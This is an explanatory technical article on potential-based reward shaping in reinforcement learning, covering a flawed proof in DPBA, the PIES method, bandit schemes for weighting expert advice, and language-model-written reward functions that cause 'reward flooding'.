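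While Φ is falling from 0, the agent receives a shaping reward smaller than the advice reward, and the difference accumulates in the potential. The agent can recover this difference later by following the advice. Over the whole of training, the discounted shaping rewards sum to 0, as the 2015 proof showed. But an agent that decides at time $t$ considers only future rewards, so the earlier shortfall does not offset the later gain in its decision.

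The same error would be harmless with a potential over states, even a changing one, because at any moment the potential is the same for every action in a state. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem about changing potentials covers that case. DPBA extended the theorem to potentials that also depend on the action, where the argument doesn't hold without the correction. Recent methods such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* use potentials over states and so avoid this error.

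### Why the claims cannot both hold

The conflict is visible without the corrected derivation. If the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average once Φ has converged, the agent from then on learns from $R+R_{adv}$, as if the advice had been added directly to the reward, and this can change the optimal policy. Any method that reproduces an arbitrary advice reward has the same problem.

The corrected formula gives the same answer. A converged potential is minus the discounted advice reward to come, so subtracting it from the base value gives

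$$Q^{\pi}_{R+F}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_{R}(s,a)+Q^{\pi}_{adv}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{adv}$ is the discounted advice reward under π. These are the values of an agent with plain advice. The requirement that α/β go to 0 makes matters worse, since it gives Φ time to settle while $Q$ is still learning. The better an implementation meets the conditions for capturing the advice, the closer it comes to plain advice.

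The 2015 paper itself contains a counterexample, the policy that holds the pole perfectly upright and so earns no advice reward. Under DPBA with a settled potential, that policy is no longer optimal, just as under plain advice.

Bahrpeyma's 2026 review sorts shaping methods by the strongest guarantee that still holds. DPBA's inventors had claimed that it preserves the optimum exactly, but Bahrpeyma moved it to the lowest class, for methods whose support is mainly empirical.

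### A two-by-two grid with a bad expert

To show the failure in practice, Behboudian and colleagues used a four-cell grid with one goal. Entering the goal earns a base reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. A bad expert gives an advice reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. The discount factor is 0.3, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In such a grid, two cells border the goal and the third lies diagonally opposite. Consider an agent in one of the bordering cells that learns from $R+R_{adv}$. If it steps into the goal, it earns 1. If it steps away to the far cell, it also earns 1, and the episode continues. It can then come back, which earns nothing, and step away again. Repeated forever, this loop is worth

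$$1+0.3^2+0.3^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.09}\approx 1.099.$$

The limit of 100 steps makes no visible difference to this figure. Looping therefore beats finishing by about 0.099, so the best policy under DPBA with a settled potential never reaches the goal.

Stepping away earns as much immediately as finishing does and leaves the chance of further reward, so it is the better choice for any discount factor above 0, even if the agent finishes on its next visit. An advice reward below 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 would have removed the problem here.

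The settled values of the two moves also show what the correction does:

| From a cell beside the goal | Value learned on $R+F$ | Current potential Φ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step away, return, finish | 1.09 | −1 | 0.09 |
| Step away and loop forever | 1.099 | −1.099 | 0 |

The last column is the discounted base reward. DPBA compares the values in the second column and chooses the loop, while the corrected version compares the sums and finishes.

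Behboudian and colleagues ran DPBA, the corrected version and an agent without advice 50 times each. They lowered the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0. They also tried four values for each learning rate (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) and kept the combination with the best area under the curve (performance summed over the whole run). The corrected version converged to the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but DPBA did not.

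An agent can also get stuck on a bad policy because it stops exploring too early. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with starting values of 0.3 and 0.5 for ε, and DPBA still failed. More exploration gives the agent better estimates of $R+R_{adv}$, and the calculation shows that stepping away is the better move under that reward.

The failure is unlikely to be due to selecting learning rates by area under the curve. That method could have excluded a setting that started slowly and ended well, but the settled values favour looping whatever the learning rates were.

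### Why the corrected version learns slowly from good advice

The correction restores policy invariance, but the agent then loses the benefit of the advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiment with a good expert, who gave a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the optimal policy, but it took longer than an agent with no advice. The researchers write that this surprised them.

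They attribute this to a time lag. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the latest potential to its estimate, but the shaping rewards that built up that estimate came from earlier potentials. Positive advice makes the potentials more and more negative, so adding the latest one subtracts more from a recommended action's estimate than the shaping rewards have so far added.

The size of this effect follows from the update rules. Let $Z(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$ be the score by which the corrected agent chooses. Adding its two updates gives

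$$Z(s,a)\leftarrow Z(s,a)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma Z(s',a')-Z(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\delta_\Phi,$$

again leaving aside the case where the next pair is the same as the last. The part with α is ordinary Sarsa without any advice. The advice enters only through $\beta\,\delta_\Phi$, which is negative for a recommended action until Φ has settled. The agent thus behaves like one that has no expert and receives a temporary penalty for doing what the expert recommends.

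Take the move into the goal, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the learning rates that worked best for the corrected agent with good advice. Its score develops as follows, compared with other learners that use the same rates:

| Score for the move into the goal after | No advice | DPBA | Corrected DPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 successes | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.190 |
| 3 successes | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.271 |

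The move's true value is 1. After three successes, the corrected agent's estimate has moved little more than half as far towards that value as the estimate of the agent without advice. The effect is worse in the far cell. The first time the agent moves towards the goal from there, the score for that move falls from 0 to −0.1, so on the agent's next visit, pushing against a wall scores higher.

The penalty fades as Φ settles. In *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, the journal version of the study, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) found that with good advice the potentials changed little after about episode 50, which is also when the corrected agent began to find the optimal policy.

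A smaller β makes the penalty smaller. In the 20 by 20 grid, the corrected agent did best with β = 0.01 and α = 0.1, which means it took in the advice very slowly. The paper lists 0.05 as the smallest rate it tried for this task, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Behboudian and colleagues conclude that even with tuned rates, the corrected method cannot use good advice to speed up learning. By the same arithmetic, a bad expert should briefly help the corrected agent, because the temporary penalty then falls on the bad moves.

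Neither version of DPBA therefore meets all three goals for a shaping method. Both accept any advice, but the original can change the optimal policy even though it can speed up learning, and the corrected version keeps the optimal policy but doesn't speed up learning. This led the researchers to policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only to choose actions.

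### Why the 2015 experiments did not reveal the error

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested only helpful advice. On cart-pole, an agent that collects as much advice reward as possible also keeps the pole up, so even a complete switch to $R+R_{adv}$ would have looked like success. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both original experiments, the grid with the same settings and cart-pole in the OpenAI Gym version. They again found that DPBA learned faster than an agent without advice, so the reported speed-up was real despite the error in the proof.

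The grid result is more surprising because the advice there was helpful and still changed the optimal policy. With $c = 1$ and γ = 0.99, the agent that maximises $R+R_{adv}$ never goes to the goal. DPBA should therefore have failed eventually, as plain advice did. It had not failed after 100 episodes because its potential was still far from converged.

The delay is long with the paper's β of 0.1. If an agent repeats one direct route, the shaping reward for its first move is about $1-0.999^n$ after $n$ trips, until the goal's influence reaches that move. After 100 trips the shaping reward is 0.095, less than a tenth of the advice reward.

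Reward cycles start out unprofitable for the same reason. Suppose an agent in the cell just left of the goal pushes down against the bottom wall and then finishes, and that pushing against a wall counts as an approved move. Plain advice gives 1 for the push. Under DPBA, the move into the goal soon has a potential of −1, and the first push earns 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. Its own potential has to fall a long way before this changes:

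| Push against the wall, then finish | Plain advice | DPBA |
|---|---|---|
| 1st push | 1 | −0.99 |
| 4th push | 1 | −0.45 |
| 8th push | 1 | 0.05 |
| After many pushes | 1 | 1 |

An agent that passes through this cell once per episode and explores with ε = 0.1 makes this push two or three times in 100 episodes, so it never reaches the point where the push is rewarding. The experiment therefore compared a learner that received the full advice reward from its first step with one that received only a fraction of it, and the difference between their curves looked like policy invariance.

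The step size may also have hidden the problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues started α at 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.999 at each update, which makes α/β go to 0 as they required. But these rates have a finite sum, 0.05/0.001 = 50, which is spread over the grid's 1,600 state-action pairs. Sarsa's convergence guarantee requires the rates for every state-action pair to have an infinite sum, since otherwise learning can stop before the estimates are right. If α falls at every time step, as the paper's notation suggests, it drops to a thousandth of its initial value after about 6,900 steps, which is less than one episode of maximum length. The agent then keeps whatever policy it has, and a flat learning curve shows only that learning has stopped. If the program instead lowered α once per episode, the rate would still have been 0.045 after 100 episodes, and the short run would be the main reason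 the failure did not appear.

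## Using advice to choose actions while leaving the reward alone

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) in 2020 alongside their correction of DPBA. The agent learns the task from the base reward alone. It learns about the expert's advice in a separate table, which it uses only to choose its next action. The table's weight falls from episode to episode until it reaches zero.

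### The algorithm

One table holds the usual estimates $Q(s,a)$. The other holds $A(s,a)$, an estimate of the discounted advice reward to come if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent updates both after every step by Sarsa's rule, using $R$ and a learning rate α for the first, and $R_{adv}$ and a learning rate β for the second. (The paper stores the second table with a minus sign, as DPBA does.) Unless it is exploring at random, the agent takes the action

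$$a=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\xi A(s,a)\big].$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. With $C = 50$, it is 0.5 in episode 26 and 0 from episode 51 onwards.

In the two-by-two grid, the bad expert gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal, and the discount factor is 0.3. If an agent next to the goal has been looping and both its tables are accurate for that behaviour, stepping into the goal has $Q = 1$ and $A = 0$, while stepping away has $Q = 0$ and $A = 1.099$.

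| Weight ξ | Score for stepping into the goal | Score for stepping away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.099 | Away |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.549 | Goal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Goal |

The choice changes when ξ falls below 0.91, which happens in the second episode for $C = 5$ and in the sixth for $C = 50$. A real agent switches later, because it first has to learn that the goal is worth 1.

At a fixed weight, PIES is very close to plain advice. Suppose both tables start at 0 and use the same learning rate, and write $Z = Q+\xi A$ for the score. Adding the two updates gives

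$$Z(s,a)\leftarrow Z(s,a)+\alpha\big[R+\xi R_{adv}+\gamma Z(s',a')-Z(s,a)\big],$$

which is Sarsa's rule for the reward $R+\xi R_{adv}$. An agent that kept ξ at 1 would therefore fall into the same reward cycles as an agent with plain advice. The benefit of the second table comes when ξ falls. Since $Q$ contains no advice reward, a lower weight immediately changes the agent's scores in every state. An agent with a single table would have to unlearn the advice one update at a time.

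### What the convergence guarantee covers

Once ξ reaches 0, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner whose starting estimates come from its first $C$ episodes. Sarsa can converge from any starting estimates, so the quality of the advice doesn't affect the end result.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) give the proof in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. It requires a table of estimates and suitable learning rates. The agent must also keep trying every action but, in the limit, choose the one with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues call this way of choosing actions GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"). An ε-greedy agent qualifies if, for example, its exploration rate in each state is a constant between 0 and 1 divided by the number of visits to that state.

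The choices matter because Sarsa learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its mistakes. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, the better of two actions is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, reversing the order, because the better action leads to a state where a random move can greatly reduce the return. Advice can distort the estimates in the same way. The looping agent in the table above had $Q = 0$ for stepping away, although the true optimal value is 0.09. Its estimates can become correct only after the advice stops influencing its actions.

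This guarantee holds in the limit of endless training and does not bound how long the agent needs after episode $C$. The agent must also keep exploring after the advice ends. In the two-by-two experiments, Behboudian and colleagues lowered ε from 0.1 to 0. If ε reaches 0 before the agent has tried the actions the expert discouraged, it may never try them. The theorem does not cover Sarsa(λ) or estimates that generalise across states, so it does not apply to the cart-pole agents.

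### Experiments with good and bad advice

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES with both experts in the two-by-two grid, but only with good advice in the larger tasks. They used the area under the curve to choose $C$ and the learning rates.

| Task | Advice | Runs | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | Good | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 2 × 2 grid | Bad | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
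| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 50 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | Good | 30 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

PIES found the optimal policy with the bad expert. With the good expert, it learned only slightly faster than Sarsa without advice, because Sarsa alone learns such a small grid in a few episodes. The gains were clearer in the 20 by 20 grid and on cart-pole, where PIES also beat the corrected version of DPBA.

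The group later added mountain car, a task in which a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine. The car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the car reaches the top, and an episode lasts at most 10,000 steps. PIES again learned faster than Sarsa alone, over 20 runs with good advice.

These results support the claim that PIES can speed up learning, but the evidence that it withstands bad advice comes from four cells. The experiments also leave out an obvious competitor, an agent that receives the advice as extra reward that shrinks over time. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the second table and how much from phasing out the advice.

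The best value of $C$ depended on the quality of the advice. In the two-by-two grid, it was the largest value tried for the good expert and the smallest for the bad one, so values outside the tested range might have done better. A designer who knew which expert was good could choose $C$ well, but would then not use the bad expert.

The researchers argue that a poor choice of $C$ does little harm. With good advice, the value of $C$ made almost no difference in the small grid. With bad advice and $C = 50$, the agent still reached the optimal policy soon after the weight fell to zero. But the delay grows with $C$, and larger tasks seem to need larger values. In the small grid, 50 misdirected episodes took at most 5,000 steps. With the best value of $C$ for cart-pole, a bad expert could influence the agent for 200 episodes.

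The size of the advice reward also matters. In the 20 by 20 grid, with an advice reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent with accurate tables would choose to collect advice forever instead of finishing until ξ falls below about 0.0101, which happens in episode 100 when $C = 100$. The PIES agents still learned faster than unadvised ones, perhaps because random exploration broke their loops or because their advice tables were not yet accurate. An advice reward of 0.01 avoids this problem because it makes finishing the better choice at every weight, and it guides the agent just as well until it first reaches the goal.

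### Earlier methods that biased the choice of actions

Using advice only to choose actions is an older idea than PIES. In *Heuristically accelerated Q-learning* (2004), Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa used a heuristic function to influence a Q-learning agent's choice of actions. In *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning* (2012), they proved convergence and an upper limit on the errors in the value estimates for a class of such methods, and introduced a version for Sarsa(λ).

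Q-learning's estimates can become correct while the agent is still following a heuristic, provided the agent keeps trying every action, because its updates ignore which action the agent takes next. Sarsa's updates depend on that action, so its estimates can become correct only if the heuristic's bias disappears. This is why the falling weight on the advice is essential to PIES.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone studied a similar approach with human trainers. In their TAMER framework, a person watches the agent and presses one button to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's rating of each action. Knox and Stone treat a rating as a judgement of the action's long-term quality, so the agent does not add up future ratings, whereas PIES adds up future advice rewards.

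The two approaches differ greatly in the cell just left of the goal in the 20 by 20 grid, with an advice reward of 1. "Right" finishes the episode and scores $1+\xi$ under both approaches, while "down" pushes against the wall. If the agent adds only the rating of the action it is considering, "down" scores at most $0.99+\xi$, so the agent finishes the episode at every weight $\xi$. If it adds up all future advice, pushing against the wall forever scores $100\xi$, which is higher than the score for "right" until $\xi$ is almost 0.

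Adding up advice helps when the expert rewards only a few important actions. If the expert approves only of going through one doorway, rating each action on its own gives the agent no guidance elsewhere in the building. In PIES, $A$ becomes higher for moves that lead towards the doorway. Behboudian and colleagues consider their approach more general for this reason, but adding up advice also brings back the incentive to loop.

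### Where to add human feedback

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways to use a trained model $\hat H$ on mountain car. They ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes, with models from two trainers. One trainer's model had performed best in a group of 19, and the other's near the middle.

The most effective method added a weighted $\hat H$ to $Q$ only when the agent chose an action. The weight shrank by 2% after each episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes. In the next best method for total reward, the agent sometimes chose its action using $\hat H$ alone, with a probability that shrank at the same rate. Adding the weighted $\hat H$ to the reward also beat ordinary Sarsa(λ), but by less. A potential based on $\hat H$ had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' ratings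 contain information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012) retested the four most successful methods on mountain car and added cart-pole. To be fully successful, a method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, in both total reward and performance at the end of training.

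| Method | Where the agent uses the ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds them to $Q$ when choosing | Full success on both tasks |
| Control sharing | Sometimes lets the model choose | Full success on both tasks |
| Q augmentation | Adds them to $Q$ when choosing and when updating | Full success on cart-pole only |
| Reward shaping | Adds them to the reward | Better than Sarsa(λ) on mountain car, no significant change on cart-pole |

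Methods did better the more they affected the choice of actions and worse the more they affected the learning updates. This fits the argument for separate tables, since an agent that uses advice only to choose actions still learns accurate values from its own experience. The ranking also held when Knox and Stone varied the weights. But the evidence comes from two simple tasks and very few trainers, and one of the researchers trained the cart-pole model.

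The 2010 comparison also showed that advice can conflict with optimistic starting values. On mountain car, where every step gives a reward of −1, an estimate of 0 is optimistic, so trying an action lowers its estimate. An agent that follows good advice therefore makes the recommended actions look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, and it can correct this only by trying the actions that the trainer disliked. Almost every method worked better when the estimates started at about −120, although Sarsa(λ) on its own did better with optimistic values. The conflict does not always cancel the gain from advice, since the PIES agents on mountain car started near 0 and still benefited.

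### Setting the weight from the agent's results

A fixed schedule lowers the weight whether or not the advice is helping. In 2012, Knox and Stone tried a more flexible rule for trainers who step in during learning. The agent gave the trainer's ratings more weight in situations similar to those the trainer had recently rated, and slowly reduced the weight elsewhere. This rule depends on how recent the feedback is and ignores its quality. They also mention a method by Sridharan that increases the weight when the agent's own policy agrees with the trainer's model. Early in training, agreement is weak evidence that the advice is good, because the agent's estimates are mostly noise. An agent that has learned a trainer's mistake will also agree with the trainer.

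Satsangi and Behboudian instead used the base reward that the agent earned. They treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to follow the expert, by taking the actions with the highest $A$, or its own estimates $Q$. The total base reward from that episode is the payout. This removes the need to choose $C$ but creates a new difficulty, because the learner's payouts change as it learns.

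### Friendly but suboptimal advice

Satsangi and Behboudian demonstrated this difficulty in a 20 by 20 grid. Reaching the far corner earns 100 and each step subtracts 0.1, so a direct route earns about 96. A second exit, at the end of the first row, earns only 5. The expert gives a reward of 0.1 for every move east, which leads the agent to the second exit for a total of about 3. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, so an agent that finds neither exit ends with a total of −200.

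The expert is friendly in that its advice quickly produces a positive result. The learner does much worse at first, even though it could eventually earn about 96. A chooser that compares average past returns therefore picks the expert in most episodes, which leaves the learner few of its own in which to improve. The learner's early failures also continue to lower its average after it has improved.

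A simulation without a grid shows how long this can last. One arm's average reward stayed at 0.5, like the expert's. The other arm's reward started at 0 and rose by 0.01 each time the chooser picked it, up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.75, the rising arm becomes the better one after about 50 picks, but the average of all its rewards so far doesn't pass 0.5 until about 110. An ε-greedy chooser with ε = 0.1 would pick the apparently worse arm in 5% of episodes, so it would need about 2,200 episodes to reach 110 picks. It preferred the constant arm throughout the simulation's 1,000 episodes.

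The same thing happened in the grid, where the ε-greedy chooser kept following the friendly expert. PIES would stop following the expert after a fixed number of episodes, but its agent's estimates could still favour the second exit. The agent would then have to find the far corner by exploring. Satsangi and Behboudian gave their learner optimistic starting estimates, which probably helped here by making untried routes attractive.

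### Three ways to choose between expert and learner

Lazy PIES (LPIES) picks each arm with equal probability until the expert's average return falls below the learner's, then drops the expert permanently. LPIES also compares past returns, but the learner gets half the episodes, so in the simulation above it would need about 220 episodes instead of 2,200. The comparison has no margin for error, so one unlucky episode can eliminate a good expert.

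Racing PIES (RPIES) also gives each arm half the episodes, but waits for stronger evidence. It estimates a range for each arm's future returns and drops the expert only when the top of the expert's range is below the bottom of the learner's. It never drops the learner. If past returns lie between 0 and 1, the bottom of the range after $n$ episodes is

$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

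where $\bar X$ is the average return so far and δ is the accepted probability of error. For the top of the range, a small neural network predicts future returns from the number of times the agent has picked the arm, and RPIES adds a similar margin.

This caution takes time. If we rescale the friendly-advice returns so that −200 becomes 0 and 96 becomes 1, the expert's return of 3 becomes about 0.69. With δ = 0.05, RPIES would need at least 75 episodes with each arm to distinguish 0.69 from 1, even if the learner had performed perfectly from the start.

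UCB-PIES (UPIES) uses the same kind of prediction but picks the arm with the highest upper estimate in each episode, so it can follow a good expert more than half the time. It can also give a weak but improving learner more chances than the learner's average would justify.

In the friendly-advice grid, the advice did not speed up learning for UPIES or RPIES. UPIES found the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and RPIES took longer. The researchers do not report LPIES results for this grid.

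With good advice, all three methods learned the grid faster than the unadvised agent. When the expert rewarded moves away from the goal, LPIES ignored it from the start, while the other two were briefly distracted and then recovered. All three also sped up a neural-network learner on cart-pole, where the expert was another network that had almost mastered the task. UPIES was the fastest because it favoured the expert. UPIES was also the only method tested on the video game Pong, and it sped up learning there too. The comparisons did not include PIES with a fixed schedule, so they don't show how much the bandit improves on a reasonable choice of $C$.

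### The assumption of steadily improving returns

RPIES and UPIES both assume that an arm's expected return never falls as the agent picks that arm more often and doesn't depend on how often the agent picks the other arm. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to use the same arm in every episode, so the agent only has to find out which one. The assumptions also justify treating the past average as a lower limit on future returns. Satsangi and Behboudian build them into the neural network by allowing only non-negative weights, so it can't predict a decline.

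Without this restriction, a run of low payouts in the simulation could lead the network to predict that the rising arm would get worse, and the method then often missed the better arm.

Satsangi and Behboudian call the assumptions strong. The second conflicts with the purpose of advice, because the learner is supposed to improve from experience gathered while following the expert. The first is doubtful for the expert's arm in particular, because practice makes the agent better at collecting advice reward, not necessarily at doing the task. If the advice rewards pushing against a wall, the agent's base return can fall as its estimates of $A$ improve. UPIES would then overestimate the return from following the expert and keep following it for too long.

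LPIES and RPIES offer some protection if the assumptions fail, because the learner gets at least half the episodes. But the agent stops following the expert only if the two arms' returns eventually differ enough to tell the arms apart. Until then, half its episodes depend on the advice.

Choosing once per episode also means that the agent must accept or reject the advice as a whole, so it can't follow a rule through most of a maze and ignore it at the one junction where the rule is wrong. Satsangi and Behboudian propose making the choice separately for every state and action. Each choice would then rest on much less evidence, and the weights would change while the agent was still learning. In 2026, Bahrpeyma listed as unresolved the relationship between how fast guidance adapts and how stable the learner remains.

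## When a language model writes the advice reward

Someone who can easily give a rule for balancing a pole on a cart may struggle to give one for controlling a robot arm or solving a maze with keys and locked doors. Researchers therefore replace the expert with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write code. The language model reads a description of the task and writes a function that rewards intermediate steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent on the base reward plus this added reward.

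The approach goes back to two systems published in 2024. In Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes hundreds of candidate reward functions, agents train on them in fast simulations, and the model improves the best ones. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, turns a task description and a compact summary of the environment into code that gives a reward at every step. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that neither system restricts its rewards to the potential-based form, so a mistake in the code can change which policy is best. These rewards carry the same risk as plain advice, although code can express much more than a single rule.

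### Thirteen tasks

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines such rewards on nine grid tasks and four continuous-control tasks. The grid tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small worlds in which the agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the continuous-control tasks, a simulated arm must reach a target or a simulated body must run or hop.

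After each step, the generated function receives the agent's observation, its action, the base reward and some labelled facts, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It returns the reward the agent learns from. The function can store information until the episode ends, so it can reward the agent only once for picking up the key. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change.

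The researchers compared two ways of using the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the one-shot method, it wrote a single function. In the refined method, an agent trained on that function for 500 episodes. The language model then received its own code, the results and any automatic warnings, and rewrote the function. It could repeat this process for up to three rewrites before a fresh agent trained on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

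The table gives the percentage of the last 100 training episodes in which the agent completed the task, averaged over ten runs. Extra reward cannot inflate this percentage because it counts only task completions.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
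| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Reacher (arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach (arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

The largest gains came in DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent must complete several steps in order and the function can detect each one. One-shot rewards were unreliable even in these tasks. In DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation between runs was 47 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for an average of 58%, so most runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

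To find out why, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in DoorKey-8×8 (uncertainty range 66% to 100%), but only 7% in Hopper.

On LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap, one-shot rewards reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%. On FourRooms, agents without shaping did best and agents with a reward written by a person did worst, so shaping can hurt performance even when a language model didn't write the reward.

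### Reward flooding

The researchers read the generated functions and found two recurring faults. Some functions misused the environment's interface, for instance by treating action numbers as compass directions when 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "go forward". These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely. Other functions gave a small reward at every step, and these rewards added up until they outweighed the reward for the task. The researchers call this reward flooding. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

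In DoorKey-8×8, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected a high shaped return but succeeded in only about 5% of episodes, because it had learned to walk in circles. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, moving forward at every step forever would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Even the tightest circle, in which every second action is a turn, is worth about 1. Reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the forward rewards. A reward of 0.02 per step is therefore large enough to compete with the task reward, as the advice reward did in the 20 by 20 grid.

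Another function for the same task gave a reward of 0.2 once for the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever would be worth 1, as much as the goal. An agent trained on this function succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. The language model then removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for reaching new parts of the grid, and success rose to 67%. Since it made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. The final function rewarded milestones only once and penalised the agent for getting stuck. An agent trained on it succeeded in 99% of its trial episodes.

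### Low success with an unchanged optimum

The 5% success rate alone does not show that the advice reward changed which policy was best. Agents trained only on the base reward succeeded 2.3% of the time in DoorKey-8×8. The best policy could not have changed for them, and they failed because they had not learned the task in 3,000 episodes. The circling agent's high shaped return and the calculation that circling yields about as much reward as finishing are better evidence against its reward.

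Longer training can also change the results considerably. In Hopper, agents without shaping had an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. In KeyCorridor, one-shot rewards gave a success rate of 31.2% after 3,000 episodes and 54.8% after 4,500.

The success rates after 3,000 episodes therefore don't show why the agent did worse on LavaGap and FourRooms. The generated rewards may have made a different policy yield more reward, or they may have slowed the agent's progress towards the same policy. The drop on LavaGap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

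### A warning rule and its false alarms

The refinement procedure has an automatic check for flooding. If the average shaped return in the trial run is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2, the program warns the language model of possible reward hacking. This rule flags the circling agent, but it can also flag an agent that is making good progress. For example, if a function gives 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door, an agent that gets both rewards in every episode but hasn't yet found the goal has a return of 1 and a success rate of 0. The warning could lead the language model to remove bonuses that were working.

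This happened systematically in the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0, while average returns were around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the rule for these tasks with one that checks whether the return falls or stagnates during the trial run. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve performance. In Hopper, refined rewards gave a return of 472 after 1,000 episodes of final training. Agents trained without shaping for 1,600 episodes reached 882.

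The evidence for false alarms in the grid tasks is weaker. When the researchers switched the rule off, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they took as a sign that the rule had been triggering unnecessary changes. But each figure comes from only three runs. In the same test, success fell from 71% to 18% when they switched off another warning, even though that warning required more than 1,000 trial episodes and so could not have appeared in a trial of 500. A 29-point change in this task could therefore easily be chance.

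The effect of the return threshold was also inconsistent across tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average success in DoorKey-8×8 from 80.0% to 98.6% but reduced it in KeyCorridor from 74.0% to 48.2%, with at most five runs per setting.

### Where the gains from refinement came from

The refined version used up to 4,500 training episodes, including the trials. Agents without shaping reached only 4.7% in DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% in KeyCorridor when they also had 4,500 episodes, so extra training does not explain the gains.

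The researchers then varied the feedback they gave the language model. In one version, the model received only the success rate, the average reward and a request to improve the function. In another, it also received a fixed list of common faults, such as reward flooding, but no warnings specific to that run.

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
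| Numbers and list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

A second attempt without an explanation of what might be wrong helped little in KeyCorridor, where most of the improvement came with the fixed list. The further gain from the warnings could have been due to chance on both tasks.

If most of the benefit comes from a fixed list, the language model could be given that list from the start. The researchers therefore gave the one-shot version the list and a complete description of the interface. They compared this version with refinement that started from the same function and used the same random seeds, running ten pairs for each of three language models.

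| Language model | Task | Better-informed one-shot | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
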